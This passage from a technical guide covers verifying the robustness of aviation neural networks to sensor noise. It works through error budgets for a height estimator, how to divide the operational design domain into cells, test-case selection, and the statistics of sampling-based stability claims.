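Weather and surfaces also disturb sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews these effects for road vehicles. Fog, rain and snow scatter a lidar's light, which shortens its range and leaves fewer measured points. Highly absorptive surfaces may return no echo. Weather affects radar less, but dirt on the antenna cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings can produce "ghost" objects when the signal arrives by more than one path. Possenti and colleagues provide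 software that simulates these faults at four levels of severity. They do not measure the size of particular sensors' errors, so a tester would have to set the levels from other data.

The perturbation set P(x) should therefore depend on the conditions as well as the network's inputs. In the height example, the tester needs separate magnitudes for asphalt, grass and standing water, and probably for several height bands. Pitch may matter too, because smooth water reflects radio waves like a mirror and can send much of the echo away from a tilted aircraft.

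The rarest ODD cells usually have the fewest recordings, so their noise magnitudes are the least certain. Using the ODD-wide average for these cells would understate the noise if the sensor performs worse in rare conditions. If a cell has no measurements, the applicant should assume a deliberately large error or exclude the cell from the ODD.

### The calculation for the height estimator

Suppose that calibration over grass gives the altimeter a bias b of up to 0.20 m and white noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.10 m. Its readings come in steps q of 0.05 m, so rounding adds at most half a step. With the noise taken at three standard deviations, the total error is

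|b| + 3σ + q/2 = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.025 = 0.525 m.

The tolerance is 0.80 m, so the permitted gain is 0.80 / 0.525, or about 1.52. This is slightly stricter than the limit of 1.6 calculated from the assumed 0.50 m.

The calculation leaves out delay and scale error. A delay of 0.1 s during a descent at 2 m/s would add 0.20 m of error and reduce the permitted gain to 1.10. An applicant who omits such terms should show that they are negligible or give them a separate allowance.

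Three standard deviations is a conventional limit, and the altimeter's noise can exceed it. Gaussian noise does so, in either direction, in about one reading in 370. With the bias at its full 0.20 m, the total error exceeds 0.525 m in about one reading in 1,500, or about four times in a ten-minute flight at ten readings per second. Real sensors may exceed these limits more often, because many produce more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

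Using four standard deviations raises the total to 0.625 m and lowers the permitted gain to 1.28. Using five raises the total to 0.725 m and lowers the gain to 1.10. The applicant should choose the multiple based on the number of readings in service and the consequence of an exceedance, and check it against the largest residuals in the logs.

Adding the terms can also be too cautious, because independent random errors rarely all reach their limits at the same moment and in the same direction. Rounding error spread evenly over one step has a standard deviation of q/√12 = 0.014 m. Combined with the noise, it gives √(0.10² + 0.014²) = 0.101 m. Adding the bias to three times this value gives 0.503 m, for a permitted gain of 1.59. If the tester measured the noise on readings that the altimeter had already rounded, σ includes the rounding error and the extra half-step counts it twice.

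It is safer to add the bias directly to the noise. The bias varies across a fleet, but an aircraft whose altimeter reads 0.20 m too high will have that error on every landing. Combining the bias with the noise as if it also varied from landing to landing would describe the fleet's average risk but understate the risk to that aircraft. Simple addition is also safer when one cause, such as low voltage, can increase several errors at once.

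If the noise doubled to 0.20 m over standing water, the total would be 0.825 m and the permitted gain 0.97. That is below the 0.985 that a single-reading estimator needs for accuracy, so no amount of training could meet the requirement. The applicant would have to average several readings, buy a better altimeter, relax the tolerance or remove standing water from the ODD.

### Bounded sets and probability distributions

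A bounded set might contain every altimeter error between −0.525 and 0.525 m. It can support a claim that no error in this range shifts the output by more than 0.80 m. That claim does not cover larger errors or how often the altimeter produces them.

A distribution supports a claim about frequency, for example that fewer than one noisy reading in 10,000 shifts the estimate by more than 0.80 m. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure of this general type. For a given level of random noise, it suggests an upper bound on the network's mean squared error that holds with high probability. Calculating it requires only the network's inputs and outputs. However, the bound is on an average, which can stay low even when a rare error is large. If 9,999 estimates are wrong by 0.10 m and one is wrong by 5 m, the root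 mean square error is only 0.11 m.

Claims about frequency are no more reliable than the distribution they are based on, and the extremes of that distribution are the hardest part to measure. A thousand residuals provide very little information about an error that occurs once in 100,000 readings. Correlation between successive errors also matters, because white noise might exceed a limit for one reading at a time, whereas a slow error could exceed it continuously for a minute. Even if both produce the same share of bad readings, the slow error is much more dangerous during a landing.

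Using both descriptions gives a stronger result. If a proof covers every error in the set, the output can leave its tolerance only when the error leaves the set:

P(shift > 0.80 m) ≤ P(error > 0.525 m).

With the bias and noise above, the right-hand side is about one in 1,500. The proof does not depend on the noise model, so if new flight data change the noise distribution, the applicant has to recalculate only the probability.

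A set of disturbances that limits each reading's error separately can be too broad for a network that reads a series of measurements. If each of 50 readings may be wrong by up to 0.525 m in either direction, the set includes series in which the error jumps from one extreme to the other between consecutive readings. A real altimeter would almost never produce such a series, but a search for the worst case may find one. The tester can exclude these series by using one shared bias for all 50 readings and limiting how fast the remaining error may change.

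### Synthetic and recorded noise

Synthetic noise from a formula is easy to generate, and a tester can apply it anywhere in the ODD. Bhatt and Kaiser tested whether synthetic camera noise gives the same results as real camera noise. They ran an image-denoising network, without retraining, on 79,164 pairs of small image patches. The patches contained either real noise or synthetic noise from their calibrated models. They scored the network's output by its peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is higher when the output is closer to a clean image.

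| Camera | Real noise | Calibrated synthetic noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 25.91 dB | 27.80 dB | 1.89 dB |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 27.48 dB | 29.21 dB | 1.73 dB |
| Sony RX100 IV | 32.57 dB | 32.86 dB | 0.29 dB |
| Sony A7R III | 36.59 dB | 37.90 dB | 1.31 dB |

The network did better on synthetic noise than on real noise for all four cameras, so tests that used only synthetic noise would have been too optimistic. A difference of 1.89 dB corresponds to a mean squared error roughly 55% higher on real noise. The gap for the main camera was 5.33 dB when the phone maker's noise figures replaced the calibrated model, so careful calibration removed most, but not all, of the discrepancy.

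Some of the remaining gap may come from image misalignment rather than noise. Bhatt and Kaiser made each synthetic image from the clean image used for scoring, so the two align perfectly. The real noisy images were separate photographs, so a tiny camera movement would lower their scores. This network outputs an image, and the gap might be smaller or larger for a network that estimates height or distance.

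Weather is harder to imitate than sensor noise. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and measured whether those that did well on synthetic disturbances also did well on photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.759 overall and 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic changes in brightness and real night scenes.

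Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic disturbances are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing networks, though not for every type of disturbance. A safety claim needs more than this comparison because a stability requirement concerns the size of the error. Even if performance in synthetic and real fog were perfectly correlated, every network could perform far worse in real fog.

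Simulated noise can also have the wrong form. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compares over nine hours of data from a real IMU with the IMU model in an underwater robotics simulator. The simulator produced mostly white noise, without the real sensor's slow bias drift. Its white noise was also about three times as strong as in a corrected model that closely matched the real unit. A test with the original model could therefore overstate the errors of a network sensitive to fast noise and understate those of a network sensitive to drift.

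A practical compromise is to use synthetic noise across the whole ODD and repeat a sample of the tests with recorded residuals. The tester adds a stretch of real altimeter residuals, in their original order, to clean simulator readings. This preserves correlations and any odd spikes missing from the synthetic noise. The residuals should come from the same surface and height band as the simulated flight, because an altimeter's noise at 25 m over grass is a poor guide to its noise at 1 m over standing water.

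## How are test cases chosen across the operational design domain?

Testers cannot check every point of an ODD, so they choose a limited number of reference inputs, apply the disturbances to each and measure how far the output shifts. To choose the inputs, they list the ODD's parameters, remove combinations that cannot occur, divide what remains into ODD cells, place test cases in the cells and check coverage. Errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones, because nobody tests a condition that is missing from the list.

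### Listing the parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts ODD parameters into environmental, operational and system health parameters. Rain is environmental, while altitude and pitch are operational. System health parameters, which are easy to forget, specify whether the product must also work with worn or failed parts. For the height estimator, one such parameter would specify whether the ODD includes flight with a dirty altimeter antenna. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper that contains LM-12, adds characteristics of the sensors, such as the brightness and blur of a camera image.

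For the height example, the list could look like this, with invented distributions and dependencies.

| Parameter | Range or values | Share of flight time | Dependence on other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 60 m | 60% between 15 and 35 m | None |
| Pitch | −5° to 10° | 80% between 0° and 5° | Above 5° mostly at heights below 15 m |
| Surface | Dry asphalt, grass, standing water | 27%, 70%, 3% | None |
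| Vertical speed | −3 to 3 m/s | Mostly near zero | Descent no faster than 1 m/s below 5 m |

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* also records the ODD in tables. Its method produced a more detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance network than earlier attempts at the same task.

Experts cannot always write down the dependencies in advance, especially those that involve weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from recorded data. Around each recorded condition they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions as

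α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and count x as part of the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two recorded conditions that each contribute 0.5 give a total of 0.75. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the functions around it.

A simpler approach would use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the data. Christensen and colleagues reject it because it can enclose conditions outside the true ODD. For example, if the aircraft flew at pitches up to 10° below 15 m but only up to 5° at 60 m, the hull would include 8° at 30 m, even if the aircraft never flew at that pitch and altitude.

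The data-driven method's threshold allows a chosen share of genuine conditions to fall outside the ODD. These tend to be isolated points, which are often the rare conditions that testers most need for stability testing. An applicant who uses this method should compare its result with a list drawn up by experts.

A parameter missing from the ODD is harder to notice than one with the wrong range. Kaakai and colleagues describe a takeoff ODD that includes altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound, but not air temperature. In warmer air the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number, so the network can receive an input that looks normal but give the wrong response for the actual conditions. No set of test cases that varies only altitude and Mach number would reveal this.

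### Removing combinations that cannot occur

The takeoff ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. Kaakai and colleagues exclude the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft because it would place an aircraft at rest on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists. EASA calls this an infeasible corner case, which lies outside the intended function and therefore outside the ODD.

Testers should remove a combination only if physics or a verified limit rules it out. The height example limits descent to 1 m/s below 5 m, but a gust could push the aircraft down faster than its control software commands. Kaakai and colleagues similarly warn about their own upper limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during takeoff.

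Impossible values are removed from the true conditions but not from the sensor readings. A height of −0.3 m is impossible for an aircraft standing on a runway, but a noisy altimeter can easily report it. The network has to handle that reading, so it belongs in the tests.

### Dividing the ODD into cells

For data sets, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with a number of subdivisions per parameter that reflects the detail required, and counting the data points in each. The same unit suits stability tests. The height example can use these bands:

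- Height: 0–5 m, 5–15 m, 15–35 m and 35–60 m
- Pitch: −5° to 0°, 0° to 5° and 5° to 10°
- Surface: dry asphalt, grass and standing water

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells. A value on the boundary between two bands, such as 15 m, belongs to the upper band. Vertical speed has no bands, so the tester varies it over its permitted range within each cell. Dividing it into three bands would triple the number of cells to 108.

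The height bands are narrowest near the ground, where a small error matters most. Variation in sensor noise within a band is another reason to split it. If calibration showed the altimeter was twice as noisy at 1 m as at 4 m, one noise level would not describe the whole lowest band.

### Placing nominal, edge and corner cases

EASA's glossary defines edge and corner cases by rarity alone. An edge case has a rare value for one ODD parameter, and a corner case has a rare value for each of at least two. Kaakai and colleagues define them by extreme values instead, so an edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit. Their formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case, but they later write "two or more", which fits their examples.

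Choosing cases by how extreme they are can give different results from choosing them by how rare they are. If an aircraft spent equal time at every height, 60 m would be extreme but no rarer than 30 m. Standing water is rare in the example, but it isn't extreme, because a surface type has no maximum or minimum. The definitions here use "extreme or rare" to cover both.

Even this leaves out rare combinations of fairly common values. A pitch of 7° and a height of 50 m may each be fairly common, but the aircraft in the example seldom has both at once. EASA defines corner cases using each parameter's distribution separately, so this combination is not one. Testers should still include it, because the training data may contain few examples of it.

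Height and pitch each have two limits, and there are three surfaces, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 extreme corners. The tester adds cases with one parameter at its limit and the others at ordinary values, then cases inside every cell. Only 4 of the 36 cells avoid both the outer limits and the rare surface, so boundary conditions make up a much larger share of the test plan than of the flight time.

Noise makes test cases at the outer limits of the ODD especially useful. A true height of 60 m is inside the ODD, but an altimeter error of 0.525 m makes the reading 60.525 m. If the readings in the training data stopped at 60 m, the network would have to extrapolate in ordinary service.

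### Finding singular points

Singular points can lie anywhere in a cell, so testers have to look for them separately. The requirements, the sensor manuals and the software that preprocesses the network's inputs are good places to start. Any angle range, conditional statement or limit at which the software clips a value can create a singular point.

Other angles can jump as compass heading does at north. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a horizontal collision-avoidance network that receives the bearing of another aircraft as a number from −180° to 180°. The number jumps when that aircraft is directly behind. A tester who adds noise must wrap the result as the sensor does, because a real sensor would never output 180.1°. Developers can avoid the jump by replacing the angle with its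 sine and cosine. For bearings of 179.9° and −179.9°, the cosines are equal and the sines differ by 0.0035.

Mode switches change the rule the system follows. A collision-avoidance system, for example, has to change its advice from "climb" to "descend" somewhere, and near that point a little noise can reverse the advice, however well the network is trained. Tests should include pairs of inputs with one on each side of the switch, closer together than the size of the noise.

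Switching sensors can also cause a jump. Suppose the software takes height from the altimeter below 50 m and from a satellite receiver above it. If the altimeter reads 0.20 m too high and the receiver 0.60 m too low, the input changes by 0.80 m at the switch. At a gain of 1, this uses up the whole tolerance before any random noise is added. Noise near 50 m could also make the software switch back and forth.

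To find undocumented switches, testers can sweep one parameter in small steps and divide each change in output by the step size. On a steep but continuous slope, this ratio levels off as the steps shrink. At a jump of 0.10 m it keeps growing, from 10 with 10 mm steps to 100 with 1 mm steps and 1,000 with 0.1 mm steps. Sweeping all 60 m of height in 1 mm steps takes 60,000 evaluations, which requires little compute for a small network. Each sweep follows only one line through the ODD, so finding a jump that occurs only at high pitch requires a sweep at high pitch.

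### Choosing cases when there are many parameters

The height example has few enough cells to test them all. Ten parameters at five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 have every parameter at its minimum or maximum. Testers can reduce the number of cases in several ways.

| Method | Cases for ten parameters at five levels | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 9,765,625 | Failures between the levels |
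| All extreme corners | 1,024 | Failures away from the corners |
| Boundary values, one parameter at a time | 41 | Combinations of extremes |
| Pairwise coverage | More than 25 | Failures that need three or more particular values |
| Latin hypercube sampling | Chosen by the tester | Most combinations, including the extreme corners |
| Adaptive sampling | Chosen by the tester | Failures far from any known weakness |

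Boundary-value testing sets one parameter at a time to its minimum, just above the minimum, just below the maximum and the maximum, while the others keep ordinary values. Ten parameters need 41 cases, four for each parameter and one with every parameter at an ordinary value. The method is good at finding clipping errors and poor extrapolation. It would test the height estimator at 60 m and at 10° of pitch separately but not together, and it would miss a gap in the training data at 22 m.

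Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values from two different parameters to occur in at least one case. Two five-level parameters have 25 pairs, so they need at least 25 cases. Ten such parameters need more than 25. With 25 cases, each pair could occur only once, so no two cases could agree on two parameters. Each case shares its value of each parameter with 4 of the other 24 cases, and these groups of 4 cannot overlap, so 25 cases can cover at most 24 / 4 = 6 parameters.

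In the height example, 12 cases can cover every pair but leave 24 of the 36 cells untested. Pairwise coverage is therefore better for finding faults quickly than for showing stability across the whole ODD.

Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are test cases and uses each slice once. With 60 cases, the height example would have one case in every metre of height and one in every quarter-degree of pitch. This spreads the cases evenly over each parameter, but the slices combine at random. With ten parameters, the chance that a given case has all ten values in the outermost tenth at either end of their ranges is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so testers have to add these extreme combinations themselves.

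Testers also have to decide how to weight the slices. If the sample follows the aircraft's flight time, only about 2 of 60 cases will be over standing water. This sampling suits a claim about how often failures occur in service, but a test of stability across the whole ODD needs a more even spread.

Adaptive sampling uses early results to choose later cases. For example, if noise shifts the estimate by 0.74 m at a height of 2 m over water, close to the 0.80 m tolerance, the tester adds cases at nearby heights and steeper pitches. The method maps a failure region with few evaluations, but it can miss a small failure region surrounded by good results. It also concentrates cases where the network is weak, so the raw share of cases that fail is likely to overstate the failure rate in service.

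The methods have different weaknesses, so combining them works better than using any one alone. For ten parameters, a tester could run all 1,024 corners, the 41 boundary-value cases and several thousand Latin hypercube cases, then search adaptively around the worst results. This requires only modest computing if each case involves evaluating the network without running a flight simulation.

### A worked case from collision avoidance

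In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar sequence of steps to VerticalCAS. This experimental system advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. The study used five parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins after reduction |
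|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Stefani and colleagues reduced the intruder's vertical rate to one bin because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. They also used one bin for the previous advice because it does not describe the positions and motion of the aircraft. These two decisions removed 99.7% of the combinations.

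They then removed encounters that could not lead to a near collision, which they defined as a vertical separation of less than 100 ft. The aircraft's greatest vertical rate, 3,200 ft/min, is 53.3 ft/s. With τ seconds left, the largest relative altitude from which it can still reach the intruder is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) ft.

At 10 s this is 633 ft, and after about 26 s it includes the full range. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's altitude. Together, the two rules cut the 192,000 combinations by 60.2% to 76,416.

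The test data were 1.97 million rows from earlier flight simulations. They covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the reduced set (2.62%). A large data set can have such low coverage because successive rows from one encounter are nearly identical. Stefani and colleagues had not designed the simulations for coverage. They present the list of missing combinations as the useful result because developers can turn it into new scenarios.

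The method also allows smaller bins where a parameter is more critical to safety, and it allows related parameters to be grouped. The study tested neither option, because it assumed constant criticality, which made all the bins for a given parameter equal in size, and it had too few parameters to need grouping. It therefore demonstrates constraint filtering and counting on a small problem, and there is not yet evidence that the method scales to larger ODDs.

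### Is it safe to drop "uncritical" parameters?

Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations is too strong for stability under noise. They explain that the system uses the previous advice to keep its advisories from oscillating. Oscillation is one of the failures that sensor noise is most likely to cause. After the reduction, a combination counts as covered if a test reached it with any one of the nine values of the previous advice. Tests could therefore cover all 192,000 combinations while reaching as little as 0.35% of the original 55,296,000.

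Dropping the intruder's vertical rate is reasonable only if the ODD is limited to intruders in level flight. Otherwise, the two filtering rules also change. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the altitude limit at 10 s rises from 633 to 1,167 ft, an adjustment the paper describes. The rule about aircraft moving apart fails. For example, if the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descends at 500 ft/min while the intruder descends at 2,000 ft/min, the gap closes at 1,500 ft/min.

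Noise makes that rule less reliable even when the intruder flies level. If the intruder is 20 ft above a descending aircraft, the two are moving apart. But a 30 ft error in relative altitude would place the intruder 10 ft below, and the network would receive the input for a converging encounter. The filter should leave a margin at least as wide as the largest sensor error.

The filters also removed 4,454 (69%) of the 6,455 combinations that the data reached, so it is not unusual for this system to be in the filtered region. Some of the removed combinations probably arose after the system's advice had begun to separate the aircraft, when noise could still cause the system to withdraw or reverse that advice.

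A tester can check whether a parameter is safe to drop by changing only that parameter and comparing both the network's output and how far noise shifts it. For stability tests of the network alone, the reduction may not be necessary. If one evaluation takes 10 microseconds, all 55,296,000 combinations take about nine minutes, and 100 noisy versions of each take about 15 hours. Reduction is more valuable for flight simulations, which take much longer to run.

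### What coverage figures leave out

A coverage percentage depends heavily on what the tester counts. The earlier study counted combinations of parameters and found 3.36% coverage. In their later paper, Stefani and colleagues examined each parameter separately, using different ranges and bins, and the simulation data reached between 64% and 100% of the bins. Anyone who saw only the later figures would think the coverage was nearly complete.

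Full bins can still have the wrong proportions. The data reached about 90% of the bins for relative altitude but clustered within 500 ft of zero, whereas the intended distribution was much wider. To measure such differences, the later paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P is the intended share of each bin and Q is the share in the data. It is zero when the two match. The paper treats values of 0.5 or more as a failure, and relative altitude scored 1.04. Another measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". EASA sets no threshold for either measure.

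The result also depends on the intended distribution. Suppose that the test cases for the height estimator follow its flight time, with 70% over grass, 27% over asphalt and 3% over water. D is zero if the intended distribution is also based on flight time, but 0.63 (with natural logarithms) if it gives each surface an equal share, which would fail. The applicant should choose the intended distribution before seeing the test data, and base it on the claim that the tests must support.

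Kaakai and colleagues link types of data to their consequences, which these figures do not do. They classify data as nominal, edge, corner or erroneous, among other categories, and by whether the developers used it in training. For each class they list possible effects and safeguards, such as monitoring for extreme values or switching to a fallback function. They provide no coverage measure and leave coverage verification to later work. A tester could count cells as Stefani and colleagues do and use these categories to decide which cases each cell needs.

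Their erroneous data include values that only appear to belong in the ODD. A scaling mistake that turned 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft would put a point in a takeoff cell that no test had reached and raise the coverage figure.

Even a genuine data point shows very little about its cell. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single point, but acknowledge that this does not show correct behaviour there. They compare this with a known problem in software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the error reaches the output. For the height estimator, a test at 4.5 m over standing water covers a cell that extends down to the ground. The output could shift by 0.30 m at the tested height and by 2 m at a height of 1 m.

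A noise-free reference input can cover a cell, so to verify stability, the tester also has to apply the relevant disturbances at the magnitudes measured for that cell. With the 11 forms of sensor error described earlier, the 36 cells give 396 combinations of cell and disturbance. Each combination needs its own entry in the results and enough noisy inputs to support the stability claim.

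## What can sampling and worst-case search establish?

Sampling estimates how often noise pushes a network's output beyond its tolerance. A worst-case search looks for one allowed perturbation that does so. Sampling can support a claim that violations are rarer than a stated rate, and a search can disprove stability with a single example, but neither can prove that no violation exists.

### The basic experiment

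A tester fixes a reference input x, such as a height of 25 m over grass at 2° of pitch, and records the output f(x). The tester then draws a perturbation δ from the perturbation model, runs the network on x + δ and records the output change d = |f(x + δ) − f(x)|. After many draws, the tester counts the changes that exceed the tolerance (0.80 m for the height estimator). Five measures can summarise the results.

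| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Largest observed change | The largest d in the sample | Tends to grow with the number of draws |
| High quantile | The change that only a small share of draws exceed, such as 1 in 1,000 | Gives no information about the changes above it |
| Violation rate | The share of draws in which d exceeds the tolerance | Treats shifts of 0.81 m and 8 m alike |
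| Decision-change rate | The share of draws after which the machine would act differently | Misses large shifts that cross no threshold |
| Empirical gain | The largest ratio of d to the size of δ | Can only underestimate the Lipschitz constant |

The decision-change rate can differ from the violation rate. If the aircraft slows its descent when the estimate falls below 5 m, a shift of 0.20 m at a height of 5.1 m is well within tolerance but can change the decision. At 40 m, a shift of 2 m violates the tolerance but does not change the decision. Most published studies of sampling and search use image classifiers, whose output is a label, so the only failure to count is a changed label.

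### How an average hides an unstable region

Suppose that a tester draws equally many samples in each of the 36 ODD cells. In 35 cells the root mean square shift is 0.10 m, and in one cell, low over standing water with the nose high, it is 2 m. Over the whole test the root mean square shift is

√((35 × 0.10² + 2²) / 36) = 0.35 m,

which looks comfortable against a tolerance of 0.80 m. If the tester weights the cells by flight time and the bad cell accounts for 0.1% of it, the figure falls to 0.12 m. Even a 95% quantile could miss the problem, because the bad cell supplies only 2.8% of the samples. The remedy is to calculate each measure separately for every cell and report the worst.

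Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers in the benchmark *PRBench* by adding random noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They counted only images that the network classified correctly without noise. On average, a conventionally trained network kept the correct label in 97.64% of the noisy versions, but only 89.82% of the images kept it in at least 99% of their noisy versions.

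A high quantile can still hide one bad cell if the errors are averaged across cells first. Levene and Harris draw noise repeatedly, calculate the mean squared error over the whole data set each time, and take the value that 95% of these results stay below. Their "robustness curves" plot this value against the noise level, and are more useful for stability tests if the tester draws one curve per cell. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* also recommends combining several measures, and rates the reliability of mean squared error as low because it depends heavily on which part of the data the tester uses.

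### How many samples are enough if none fail?

Let p be the probability that one sample violates the tolerance. The probability that n independent samples contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p, the tester chooses n so that this probability is no more than a small value α:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 samples. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/p samples, so a claim ten times stricter takes ten times as many. The confidence describes the test procedure, which would pass a network with a violation rate of 0.001 or more at most 5% of the time.

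The same calculation applies to the largest observed change. If the largest of 2,995 independent changes is 0.70 m, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that no more than one change in 1,000 exceeds 0.70 m. The claim holds for any distribution of output changes.

The meaning of p depends on how the tester draws the samples. If all 2,995 samples are perturbations of one reference input, the claim covers only that input. To make a claim about a cell, the tester needs a new reference input for every sample. Suppose that a network always fails at 5% of the inputs in a cell and never at the rest. If the tester uses 30 reference inputs with 100 perturbations each, all 3,000 samples have a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of passing together. The tester would then claim a violation rate below 0.001 when the true rate is 0.05.

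A cell's violation rate can be correct without showing whether the violations are concentrated at a few inputs. A rate of 0.001 might mean that at each reference input, one perturbation in 1,000 causes a violation, or that every perturbation causes one at one reference input in 1,000.

### Claims about 36 cells at once

The more cells are tested, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. If all 36 cells had a violation rate of exactly 0.001, each would have a 5% chance of passing a test with 2,995 samples. The chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

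The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the claims. With α = 0.05/36, the tester needs 6,576 samples per cell, or 236,736 in total, to be 95% confident that the claims hold in all 36 cells at once. Separate claims for all 396 combinations of cell and disturbance would need 8,973 samples each, or about 3.6 million in total, which would take 36 seconds at 10 microseconds per evaluation.

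An applicant who accepts the ODD only if every cell passes at the first attempt does not need the correction. The applicant would then wrongly accept the ODD only if every bad cell passed by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5% because no single bad cell has a higher chance of passing. This reasoning fails if the applicant keeps the cells that pass and repairs or retests the others, so 6,576 is the safer number to plan for.

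### What to claim when some samples fail

A violation does not rule out a claim about rates. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit p_U on the violation rate after k violations in n samples. It finds the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability α:

Σ C(n, j) · p_Uʲ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from n. With k = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula.

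For 3 violations in 10,000 samples, the observed rate is 0.0003 and the 95% upper limit is 0.00078, so the tester can still claim a rate below 0.001. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, with an upper end of 0.00088, so the tester should state which one they used. The three violations still disprove local stability at those inputs if the perturbations were inside the allowed set.

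The tester has to fix the sample size before starting. A plan that allows one violation needs 4,742 samples to support a violation rate below 0.001, and a plan that allows three needs 7,752. If the tester draws 2,995 samples and continues to 4,742 only when one of them fails, a network with a violation rate of exactly 0.001 will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Flight recordings and rates per hour

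All these formulas assume independent samples, and successive readings from one flight are not independent. At ten readings per second, a ten-minute flight contains 6,000 readings. Suppose that the altimeter error has a correlation time of 10 s, so each error keeps a fraction φ = 0.990 of the previous one. For estimating the average error, the readings are worth only

6,000 × (1 − φ) / (1 + φ) = 30

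independent ones. The equivalent number for counting violations is different, but also far below 6,000.

A bias that changes only when the altimeter powers on is worse still, because each flight provides only one sample of it. Supporting the claim with flight recordings alone would then require 2,995 flights. With synthetic noise, the tester can draw a new bias for every sample. For a network that reads a series of measurements, one sample is a whole series with its own bias and correlated errors.

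A low violation rate per input can also mean many violations per hour. At ten readings per second, the network runs 36,000 times an hour, so a violation rate of 0.001 per reading means an average of 36 violations an hour. A claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 hours requires a rate below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per reading, and about 108 million samples without a violation to support it. Running that many samples through a small network takes only 18 minutes. It is harder to show that the noise model is accurate for errors this rare.

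Such a calculation must weight each cell by the share of flight time spent in it. If the violation rate is 0.01 over standing water, where the aircraft spends 3% of its time, water adds 0.01 × 0.03 × 36,000 = 10.8 violations to the average flight hour. An hour spent entirely over water would have 360 violations.

An hourly average also doesn't show whether violations occur in a row, and 36 consecutive violations leave the aircraft with a wrong height for 3.6 seconds. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor that accounts for such runs in a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The monitor can limit the number of bad outputs per minute, or raise an alarm when a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. It can ignore brief errors because the steering controller corrects for them. A stability requirement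 could use the same kind of limit, and the tester would then count the minutes that break it instead of individual readings.

### Estimating very rare violations

Simple sampling takes a lot of computation for large networks or very low rates. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multilevel splitting, an older technique that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For the height estimator, it would work as follows.

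1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and calculate the output change for each.
2. Find the level that the largest 10% of the changes reach, and discard the other perturbations.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps. Reject any step that takes its output change below the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the proportions of the perturbation model.
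5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.80 m.

With levels L₁, L₂ and so on, the violation probability is the product

P(d > 0.80 m) = P(d > L₁) × P(d > L₂, given d > L₁) × …

Every factor except the last is about 0.1. If each of seven rounds keeps 10% of the samples, and 30% of the final set exceed the tolerance, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

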